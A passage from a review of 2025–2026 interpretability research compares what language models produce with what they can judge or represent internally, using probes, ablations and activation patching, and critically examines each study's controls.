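So these models could often recognise a poor answer after failing to write a better one. Underwood and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have changed how well models judge answers relative to how well they produce them, or that historical imitation may be easier to criticise than to do. The test doesn't refute the 2023 paradox as West and colleagues stated it, because nobody has measured how well people do on Chronologic. It also covers only cases where the models failed, and some of the rejected answers may have been recognisable by their style.

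Results for the newest models are more mixed. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had nine reasoning models solve maths problems and grade solutions to them. Some solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, with steps that were missing, out of order or circular, or with a fact the problem hadn't given. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25% of the badly reasoned solutions and GPT-5 marked down 52%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, marking down 83%.

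In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution stated that the number of trucks was "axiomatically mandated to be 20" and cited invented principles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. The models seem to have relied on the final answer. When the team added one to that answer in solutions that four open models had wrongly passed, the models changed their verdicts in 50% to 87% of cases.

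This study also tested 195 people. They solved 81% of their problems and correctly graded 75% of the badly reasoned solutions, a much smaller drop than in most of the models. Claude Fable 5 graded better than the participants, on a set that included harder problems. People were also close to chance when a step was missing. Leaving out a step that a reader can easily fill in is a mild fault, so some of the apparent failures by people and models may be leniency.

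Underwood and colleagues had the model compare a poor answer with a good one, while Sun and colleagues had it judge a single solution whose final answer, its most noticeable feature, was correct. A similar difference appeared in the dispute over grammar, where models ranked pairs of sentences far better than they judged single ones. Whether a model judges better than it produces seems to depend at least as much on the form of the judging task as on the model.

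The difference between judging and producing may also depend on how well the model has learned the material. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested models on invented facts and found that they verified facts better than they produced them, but only within a certain range of exposure during training. Reasoning before a verdict doesn't always help. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions that the researchers had altered, often by leaving out an essential phrase. Both reasoning models accepted 78 altered definitions that at least one ordinary model had rejected. In some cases, the model noted the problem in its written reasoning but still approved the definition.

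### Predicting actions and explaining them

Concepts such as wanting and believing allow a similar comparison, because we use them both to predict what people will do and to explain what they have done. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's predictions fit its explanations. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think and want.)

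In their scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o received Jason's tastes and beliefs, along with what the containers really held, and predicted which one Jason would open. The researchers took its predictions from the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket". Of the rules they compared, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with one that combines desires, beliefs and effort as people do. But the test was easy, because the basket is worth the walk in only 4 of the 27 combinations of tastes and beliefs, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time.

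A second scenario replaced the containers with two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit with action and romance. GPT-4o's predictions in the two scenarios correlated at only 0.48, its inferences about beliefs at 0.78, and its inferences about desires at 0.18. The authors treat the scenarios as logically equivalent and conclude that the model has no abstract theory of mind.

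But the scenarios are not quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that holds both, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance, and might reasonably wait for a pure action film. If a perfectly consistent reasoner did so and otherwise chose as before, its predictions in the two scenarios would correlate at about 0.78 rather than 1. This difference could account for some of the drop to 0.48, but a good part remains unexplained.

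The third test avoids this problem because it stays within one scenario. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which explanations a model's own predictions imply:

$$P(\text{desire} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{desire}) \times P(\text{desire})$$

Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. GPT-4o might give a 90% chance that Jason walks to the basket if he likes only apples, and 10% if he likes both fruits. If the two tastes were equally likely beforehand, the model should assign "only apples" nine times the probability of "both fruits" after being told that Jason walked to the basket. If it assigned them equal probabilities, its explanation would contradict its prediction.

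GPT-4o's explanations fell well short of matching its predictions in this way. It also fell short on a more lenient test, which required only that the beliefs and desires it inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the explanations and predictions are unrelated, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a result below the maximum could still reflect a partial connection. They ran the tests in November 2024 on one model that didn't reason before answering, and they didn't give people the same tasks. People who predict Jason's choice sensibly might also struggle to say how likely each combination of tastes and beliefs is after seeing what he chose.

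## Information in hidden states that answers leave out

GPT-4o's answers can't show whether it lacks a consistent picture of what Jason wants or has one and fails to use it, and its hidden states aren't public. With open models, researchers can check whether the hidden states contain information that the answers leave out. The similarity comparisons described earlier use all the numbers in a hidden state together. A probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from hidden states, can pick out the combination of numbers that predicts that property.

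### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model's hidden states show which words a reader would stress. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Two stressed words have the hidden states (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two unstressed words have (1, 3) and (1, 5). The averages of the two groups are (3, 2) and (1, 4), and subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −2). These are the probe's weights, $\theta$. For a new word with hidden state $h$, the probe subtracts the average of all four training words, $m = (2, 3)$, and calculates

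$$\theta \cdot (h - m)$$

For a word at (3, 2.5), this gives 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 3. The result is positive, so the probe classifies the word as stressed. Other linear probes get their weights in different ways, but they also multiply each number by a weight and add up the products.

Training sets the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on words it hasn't seen. They either count its correct answers or calculate the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stressed word scores higher than a randomly chosen unstressed one. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off score, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

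A probe can score well at predicting which words people stress even if the model hasn't computed stress. For example, people rarely stress "the", and a probe can learn this from its training labels as long as it can identify the word from the hidden state.

### Stressed words in audiobooks

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, dealt with this problem by probing the same model at different layers. They used recordings of audiobooks in which software had labelled each word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent from its pitch, loudness and length. Text can't fully determine these labels, since two people reading the same passage got the same label on only 64% of words. The researchers trained linear probes on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and also prompted the model to label the words itself:

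| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Always giving each word its most common label | 62.0% |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 62.9% |
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Prompt without examples | 58.6% |
| Prompt with 500 examples | 62.0% |

The embedding layer holds the numbers each token starts with, before the model takes any context into account, so a probe on this layer can learn only what each word is usually like. The probe on the best layer had the same design and training data, so its extra 3.8 points must come from what the model computed about the context.

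This reasoning works only if the probe is simple, because a powerful one works out most of the context for itself. The researchers also tried a small neural network that reads the whole sentence in both directions. It got 67.8% right from Qwen's hidden states, and still got 66.6% right when they replaced each word with a fixed list of random numbers.

The comparison with the prompt is less even, because the probe learned from about 116,000 utterances and the prompt contained at most 500. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that the training data only makes the probe a more precise measuring instrument and doesn't help the model. That argument justifies the comparison between layers, but the probe also learned how these readers usually treat each word, which the prompted model had to guess or infer from its examples.

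Comparing different occurrences of the same word removes that advantage. On 948 words that were prominent in some places but not others, the AUC was 0.69 for the probe on the best layer and 0.52 for the probe on the embedding layer. The prompted model's AUC was 0.53 without examples and 0.63 with 500. Its answers therefore reflected context, though less fully than its hidden states did. The accuracy figures alone would not have shown this.

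The team also tried three wordings of the instructions and three answer formats with GPT-4o and two other commercial models. The format made more difference than the wording. With Qwen, asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest, instead of which were prominent, changed accuracy by half a point or less. Asking which of two words was more emphasised, for every pair in a sentence, lowered accuracy by one point.

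The researchers took whichever allowed label Qwen gave the highest probability as its answer, so badly formatted answers can't explain its gap. Misplaced cut-offs between the three levels don't explain the gap either, because a correction to the label probabilities, fitted on 500 utterances, raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%.

The paper's preferred explanation is that a prompted model gives a plausible way to read the sentence aloud, which may differ from the recorded reading. GPT-4o, for example, gave the highest level of emphasis to 81% of final words, compared with 32% in the recordings. If so, part of the gap exists because the model and the labels use different ideas of emphasis, much as people and models used different kinds of similarity for "cat", "rat" and "meow".

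### Grammar apart from probability

In the dispute over grammar, string probability ranked matched pairs well and single sentences badly, because it also reflects a sentence's length and meaning. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a purer signal in the hidden states. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using the hidden state at the last token. The team then tested it on established collections of good and bad sentences. These are approximate results for OLMo 2 7B:

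| Test | String probability per token | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within matched pairs | 78% | 85% |
| BLiMP, ranking any good sentence above any bad one | 61% | 76% |
| CoLA, ranking single sentences | 68% | 79% |
| SyntaxGym, ranking single sentences | 53% | 63% |

Random damage seldom produces errors as neat as "The cats licked itself", so the probe must have picked up something fairly general. It improved most on the unmatched BLiMP sentences, though it still ranked about a quarter of them wrongly. This is some progress towards the cut-off for single sentences that Leivada and colleagues had asked for.

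The probe picked up more than string probability. Its scores correlated with probability at only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and the test. When both sentences were grammatical, it was also worse than probability at identifying the one that described a likelier event, such as an actor winning an award rather than a battle.

The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in six other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, its AUC was 0.83 for Swedish and 0.67 for Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for string probability. But on matched pairs in Dutch, string probability did better than the probe in all four models tested.

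In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) applied the simple probe from the example above, the difference between two averages, to 25 models. They trained it on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 sentence patterns. The probe succeeded on a pattern if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13% of the patterns for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% for Qwen3 14B.

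On matched pairs, this probe did between 13 points worse and 7 points better than string probability, and generally did better in larger models. Wang and colleagues' probe had beaten probability overall in every model they tested, including one with a billion parameters. Li and Kim used a simpler probe and only the final layer, which probably explains much of the difference.

Two controls suggest that the probes detected the errors themselves rather than other differences between the sentences. In "The dogs likes", the error appears only at "likes". Probes on the word before the error found nothing, even though the sentences in a pair may already differ there, while probes on the error itself often succeeded. The researchers also trained probes on improbable good sentences and probable bad ones. A probe that relied on probability would have given the wrong answers in testing, but accuracy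 fell by at most about 3 points.

Probes transferred widely in the best models but inconsistently in others. When Li and Kim trained a probe on one sentence pattern and tested it on another, it succeeded in 94% of combinations for Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 56% on average across all models. A probe could count as successful with modest accuracy, and in the five best models, successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on English did nearly as well on other languages in the Llama models, but their performance dropped much more in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B.

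### Ranking answers a model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a similar comparison for facts. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as how well it ranks possible answers to a question:

$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

The ranking can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

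One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probability of "True" when checking it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
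| BMW engines | No | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | near 0 | near 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly, although it gave even the best answer a score below one half.

The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models and added the true answer if it hadn't come up. The probe gave a higher $K$ than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though no correct answer had appeared in 1,000 attempts.

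Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among them.

### Missing facts and failed recall

An output score can also fall short because of how the question was put, and Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, varied the questions instead of looking inside the models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. In their terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. The model "knows" the fact if it can also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. (Where did Oasis play their first gig? Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?)

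The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly.

The definitions create some of this gap. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each test and question, it would encode 99.75% of facts but know only 81%. Results for the same fact are surely related, so the real effect should be smaller. The passage may also contain clues that let a model infer the answer.

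GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when tested in the original direction and 74% in reverse, with the same rule applied to both. Reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models when the answers were multiple-choice. The models could evidently recognise many answers that they couldn't produce. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some "hidden knowledge" may consist of such answers, and that the right context could elicit it without access to hidden states.

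### What the controls leave open

One objection to all of the probing results is that the probe may have learned the task itself. Training a probe on shuffled labels measures what it can achieve when there is nothing to learn, but doesn't rule out a real pattern that has little to do with the property being studied. The embedding-layer control rules out patterns in single words if the probe reads the relevant word. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before Llama 3.1 8B answers, whether the model knows a fact. The probe's AUC was 0.95, compared with about 0.5 at layer 0. But if every prompt ends with the same token and the probe reads that position, layer 0 is the same for every question and must give 0.5, even if the question's wording is enough to predict whether the model knows the fact. The study's other controls are more useful here. Question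 length gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and the fact's popularity at most 0.60.

A more general check is to train a classifier on the text alone. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified what kind of capability a request called for 79% of the time when the wording was misleading, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers. A better text classifier might narrow that gap, so this check can't be conclusive.

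In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the answer's text matched or beat probes on hidden states. This matters for *Inside-Out*, whose probe may have partly learned to recognise how the dataset writes names. The probe's correct training examples all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones came from sampling at a high temperature. The true answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the lists had the dataset's wording too. They kept the training questions separate from the test questions, so the probe couldn't simply memorise answers, but none of the three output scores they compared it with tests whether it relied on wording.

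Villuri and colleagues also show that information missing from an answer may still be present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on the hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for forms of argument the probe had not been trained on. But the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off for this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the score difference.

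A misplaced cut-off doesn't explain every gap. Recalibration barely helped in the emphasis study, and $K$ in *Inside-Out* depends only on ranking, so moving the cut-off wouldn't change it. But a researcher who compares a probe only with a model's final answers can't tell hidden information from a bias towards "yes".

The other main objection is that a model may not use the information a probe can read. The controls above don't address this, because they change the probe, its training data or its inputs, not the model's computation. When the information also shows up in the output probabilities, as with Qwen3 0.6B, it probably influences the output, but too weakly to change the answer. Otherwise, it may be a by-product of some other computation.

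*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) hints that what a model represents can differ from what it reports. It describes one probe for whether a maths problem can be solved and another for whether the model's output will describe it as solvable, and reports that the two probes use different directions in the hidden states. This is weak evidence by itself, because probes trained on different labels usually have different weights. To find out whether an answer depends on either direction, researchers would have to change the hidden state along that direction and see whether the answer changes.

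## Whether the same fact is stored separately for each task

Unlike probes, ablations can test which parts of a model an answer depends on. In an ablation, researchers usually switch off attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, or neurons, the small units of the feed-forward layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and several hundred thousand neurons.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, used ablations to test whether a model stores a fact once, for use in every task, or separately for each task. They start by comparing the model to a well-designed database, where every query about the capital of France reads the same entry, so the answers can't conflict. If a language model had one entry for open questions and another for multiple choice, two conflicting answers could both reflect what it had stored, and editing or deleting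 one entry might leave the other intact.

### When a fact appears in each format

Before looking inside any model, the researchers studied how facts appear during training. They tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which are copies of the model that its developers saved at different points in training and published. The tests used 230 facts of five kinds: capitals, official languages, the countries where landmarks stand, the cities where companies have their headquarters, and the instruments musicians play. Each fact came in six formats, with ten wordings of each. The last two columns of the table are explained below.

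| Format | Example | Format works from step | Facts on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 | 32% |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap for "Paris" | 70,000 | 47% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 | 50% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities | 99,000 | 72% |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | 868,000 | 42% |
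| Verification | "The capital city of France is Paris": true or false? | last stage of pretraining | 65% |

A fact counted as retrieved in a format when the average probability of the right answer's first token, corrected for guessing, was above 0.6. If $p$ is the probability and $c$ is the chance level, the condition is

$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c} > 0.6$$

Therefore, $p$ has to exceed 0.70 with four options and 0.80 for true or false. A format counted as working once the model retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

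The test itself is a deadline. Suppose the model first completes "The capital city of France is" correctly at step 80,000, and multiple choice starts to work at step 99,000. If both formats draw on one entry, the model should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000, because it has the fact and can handle the format. If it first picks Paris at step 300,000, the fact is late. For a fact that first appears in another format at step 150,000, the deadline for multiple choice is 150,000. In symbols, with $E$ for the step at which something first appears,

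$$E(\text{fact, format}) \le \max\big(E(\text{fact, any other format}),\ E(\text{format})\big)$$

Elhelo and colleagues call this the co-emergence hypothesis. The fact appeared late or never in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format they could test, and in 50.3% for a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Changing the 0.6 threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model (50.9% and 49.2%). For the larger model, the rate fell to 44.7% at 0.4 and 33.5% at 0.8, though the stricter threshold left only about two thirds as many combinations to test.

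Nearly half is a high rate, but the rule is strict. Negative multiple choice started to work at step 868,000, when the model could probably retrieve most of the facts in some other format. The rule required all of those facts to work in the new format at that same checkpoint, when the model had just reached a quarter. A model that improves at a format gradually, starting with the easy facts, will fail to meet this rule for many facts even if it stores each fact only once.

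Completion has the lowest rate in the table, possibly for another reason. "The capital city of France is" can also continue with "a" or "one of", so the probability of "Paris" may stay below the threshold even if the model has learned the capital. Probability was split in the same way between "wrench" and "spanner".

A second test doesn't depend on deadlines. It divides the variation in the right answer's log probability into parts:

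$$\log P = \text{average} + \text{fact} + \text{format} + (\text{fact} \times \text{format}) + \text{wording}$$

Some facts and some formats are easier than others. The researchers argue that if the model retrieves a fact in the same way in every format, a harder format should be harder by the same amount for every fact, and the fact-by-format term should be zero. It wasn't zero at any checkpoint. In the final 7B model, it explained 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact and 3% for the format. Differences between wordings within a format explained 39%, more than the fact-by-format term.

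However, a single entry per fact can also produce this interaction. Suppose each fact has one strength $s$, each format has one difficulty $d$, and the probability of a right answer is $1/(1+e^{-(s-d)})$. Going from an easy format ($d=0$) to a hard one ($d=2$) lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88 for a strong fact ($s=4$) and from 0.50 to 0.12 for a weak one ($s=0$). The log probability falls by 0.11 for the strong fact and by 1.43 for the weak one, so rejecting the simple sum doesn't rule out a shared store. The test also pools five kinds of fact, so the interaction term includes any tendency for, say, instruments to be easier than capitals in a particular format.

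### Searching for the parts behind one answer

The second half of the study used other models: OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Gemma 2 9B and, for two kinds of fact, Gemma 2 27B. For each combination of a fact and a format, such as the capital of France as an open question, an automated search looked for a small set of heads and neurons that the answer depends on, called a mask. Each head and neuron started with a score that neither included nor excluded it. Over 2,500 steps, the search adjusted the scores to reduce the sum of several penalties, and by the end each head and neuron was either in the mask or out of it.

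The penalties correspond to what the researchers wanted the set to be:

- **Necessary.** With the set switched off, the probability of "Paris" should fall to zero, or to the chance level if the question lists options.
- **Sufficient.** The researchers replace "France" with a placeholder such as "xx", so that the model can't tell which country the question is about. They then copy in what the set computed when the prompt did say "France". The probability of "Paris" should recover.
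- **Specific.** Neither step should affect the same format for other countries, or the capital of France in other formats.
- **Small.** The set should contain as few parts as possible.

Activation patching copies the output of chosen parts of a model from one run into another. It shows what those parts can contribute when the rest of the model lacks the information. This complements ablation, which shows whether the model can easily do without them.

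The results for official languages in OLMo 2 7B are representative. Switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy for the same fact in other formats, and for other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Patching restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 10% to 93% and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 2%.

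Elhelo and colleagues measured all this on wordings that the search hadn't used. For the effect on other facts, they used facts that the search hadn't used either. They had not allowed sets for the same fact to share any parts, so they repeated the search without that rule, and the sets still barely overlapped. The number of neurons two sets shared, divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged 0.05. Two sets of 100 neurons would then have about ten in common, whereas random sets from the same layers would share fewer than one.

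### Whether separate parts mean separate storage

The researchers argue that their results rule out the alternative, in which the model stores each fact once and has separate machinery for reading it out in each format. If that were the case, switching off the machinery for one format should harm every fact in that format, and switching off a stored fact should harm it in every format. They observed neither.

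However, the search penalised these two kinds of harm, so if a model had a shared entry for Paris, the search would have had to leave it out of the set. The experiment shows that small sets of parts exist whose removal mostly affects one fact in one format, but it doesn't rule out important parts that the formats share. Shared parts could account for much of the accuracy that remained in the cases where the target lost only 10% or 29% of its accuracy.

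Shared parts could even be inside the sets. Suppose two neurons affect the model's support for "Paris" like this:

| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | +2 | +2 |
| Neuron B | +2 | −2 |
| Effect of removing both | −4 | 0 |

Neuron A helps equally in both formats, yet a set containing A and B looks specific to open questions. A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons may well find combinations like this. Testing on new wordings helps rule out sets that work only for the prompts used in the search, but this kind of cancellation could carry over to new wordings. A harder test would use a format that the search wasn't trained to leave unaffected. It would also help to run the same search on two wordings of one open question. If it found separate sets for those too, finding separate sets for open questions and multiple choice would be weak evidence that the model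 stores the fact separately for each task.

The sets also don't show how many copies of a fact a model has. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest repeating the search within a single format after excluding the parts already found. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found evidence of redundancy by varying the language of a question while keeping the task the same. They studied models that send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They picked out the experts that seemed to matter for each question by comparing languages in which a model answered correctly with languages in which it didn't. Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts removed the correct answer in over 40% of cases. In the remaining cases the model still answered correctly, either because it had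 other routes to the fact or because the method had picked the wrong experts. The researchers take the results to suggest that storage is redundant and widely dispersed.

The choice of facts also limits the conclusion. Elhelo and colleagues studied only facts that a model already got right in every format, with at least 75% accuracy in formats where it produces the answer and 85% where it chooses or checks one. This left 17 to 51 facts for most combinations of model and kind of fact. The ablations therefore tested only facts on which the formats agree. If the model stores these facts separately, the copies match, so separate storage doesn't by itself lead to conflicting answers. The late facts came from OLMo 3, and nobody has searched for the parts of the model behind them.

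Capitals and official languages are also among the simplest kinds of knowledge, since each question has one short answer. A concept like "lizard" has hundreds of properties, many of them a matter of degree. A model might store such a concept in either a more unified or a less unified way than a capital city, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

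The sets were not equally clean for all formats. The study gives each one an "entanglement" score, which is the average of three numbers: the share of the target's accuracy that survives the ablation, the change in other facts, and the change in other formats. If an ablation removes 80% of the target's accuracy and changes the others by 4% and 6%, the score is

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06}{3} = 0.10$$

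Formats in which the model produces an answer averaged 0.11, and formats in which it chooses or checks one averaged 0.21. The researchers conclude that choosing and checking share more parts with other tasks. Most of the difference comes from verification (0.25) and negative multiple choice (0.24). Ordinary multiple choice averaged 0.15, close to the 0.12 for open questions.

A high score is also ambiguous. A set whose removal had no effect on anything would score 0.33, because the target would keep all of its accuracy. Target accuracy typically fell least for negative multiple choice, so its high score may partly mean that the search failed to find what the answer depended on.

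The training checkpoints reveal a similar asymmetry. When a fact had appeared in a format that requires production, it appeared on time in another format in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. When it had appeared in a format that requires choosing or checking, the range was only 3% to 42%. (Both ranges leave out verification as the second format, because it started to work so late that most facts met the deadline.)

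Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models could pick out answers to reverse questions that they couldn't produce. But the finding also fits a single store in which some facts have weaker entries than others, with no second entry for the same fact. A weak entry for Canberra may be enough for a model to choose it over three other cities but not to produce it unprompted.

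### What written reasoning draws on

If a model has separate routes to a fact, writing out its reasoning before it answers might let it use several of them. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, it could write the capital as a plain statement and then look for that city in the list. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by reusing the sets they had found and adding an instruction to think step by step.

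They correctly predicted that reasoning would make up for the loss of a format's own parts, and that answers reached by reasoning would suffer more than direct answers when another format's parts were missing. For landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, switching off a format's own parts lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. For each fact, they then switched off the parts of whichever other format did the most damage. This lowered direct accuracy by at most 8% and accuracy after reasoning by 11% to 31%.

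The second result is less clear than it looks. The search had trained the sets to spare other formats when the model answered directly, so the small losses there are partly a product of the method. It hadn't trained them to spare written reasoning of up to 200 tokens, in which one early mistake can spoil the answer. This is the study's closest test of the sets under conditions the search hadn't covered, and the sets were less specific there.

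The first result also has competing explanations. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked why reasoning helps with simple factual questions that have no steps to work through. They compared models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning produced correct answers that the models almost never gave otherwise. On one of the two test sets, it nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts.

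Part of the benefit had nothing to do with what the model wrote. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy was well above that of direct answers:

| Test | No reasoning | Repeated filler | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

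Repeating "Let me think." helped more than including it once, so the extra computation itself seems to matter. Too much filler made the results worse again.

The content of the reasoning mattered as well, especially over many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. It still answered correctly when the researchers switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the tenth king. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

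This only indirectly supports the idea that reasoning gives a model other ways to retrieve a stored fact. Gekhman and colleagues didn't look at which parts of the models were involved, and they explain the benefit of reasoning by extra computation and the recall of related facts, not by the use of parts involved in other tasks. Either explanation could also account for a model recovering from an ablation. Calderon and colleagues add that reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that models hadn't encoded, a much smaller share than of the facts they had. So reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already encoded, whether they are stored in one place or several.

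### Attention heads that name the task

A model can also fail to give an answer it has stored because it doesn't identify clearly enough what task the prompt calls for. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied this with 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word or translating it into French. They presented each task both as an instruction that describes it ("The capital city of Japan is") and as examples that only illustrate it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at giving opposites of the same words differed by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt.

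The researchers compared each attention head's output with the lists of numbers that the model uses to score tokens, to find the words that the output most resembled. For some heads, these were words for the task. One head in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B gave "cities" and "towns" for both styles of prompt about capitals, and "companies" and "firms" for prompts about who makes a product. Other heads gave "opposite" and "reverse" for prompts about opposites. Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads and distinguish them from retrieval heads, whose outputs resemble the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

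Among prompts that led to correct answers, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Unrelated tasks tended to use different heads. The bar for inclusion was low, since a head qualified if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its top ten words was on a list of terms for the task. The researchers found comparable sets of heads when they varied these settings and when they had other language models write the lists.

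Activation patching showed that these heads influence the answer. The team averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, so that the average would carry "capital city" but not "Tokyo". They then inserted the averages, multiplied by a chosen factor, into a prompt that said only "Japan:". This recovered about 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but averages from prompts about currencies didn't have the same effect on questions about capitals.

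The same heads help explain failures. Prompts that led to wrong answers generally activated fewer of them, and less strongly. As the researchers added examples to a prompt, the number or strength of the active heads rose along with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks. To test whether weak activation causes failures, they replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with amplified averages from prompts that had worked. More of the retrieval heads then pointed to the right answer, but the change repaired only "a portion" of the failed prompts. In three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, it repaired 12% to 50% of them.

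Weak activation therefore causes some failures, but it leaves many unexplained. The amount of amplification also matters. In a test with computer code, moderately strengthening the heads for Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but strengthening them too much made it repeat "Python Python". Amplifying a signal may be enough to produce an answer even where a weak signal wasn't the original problem.

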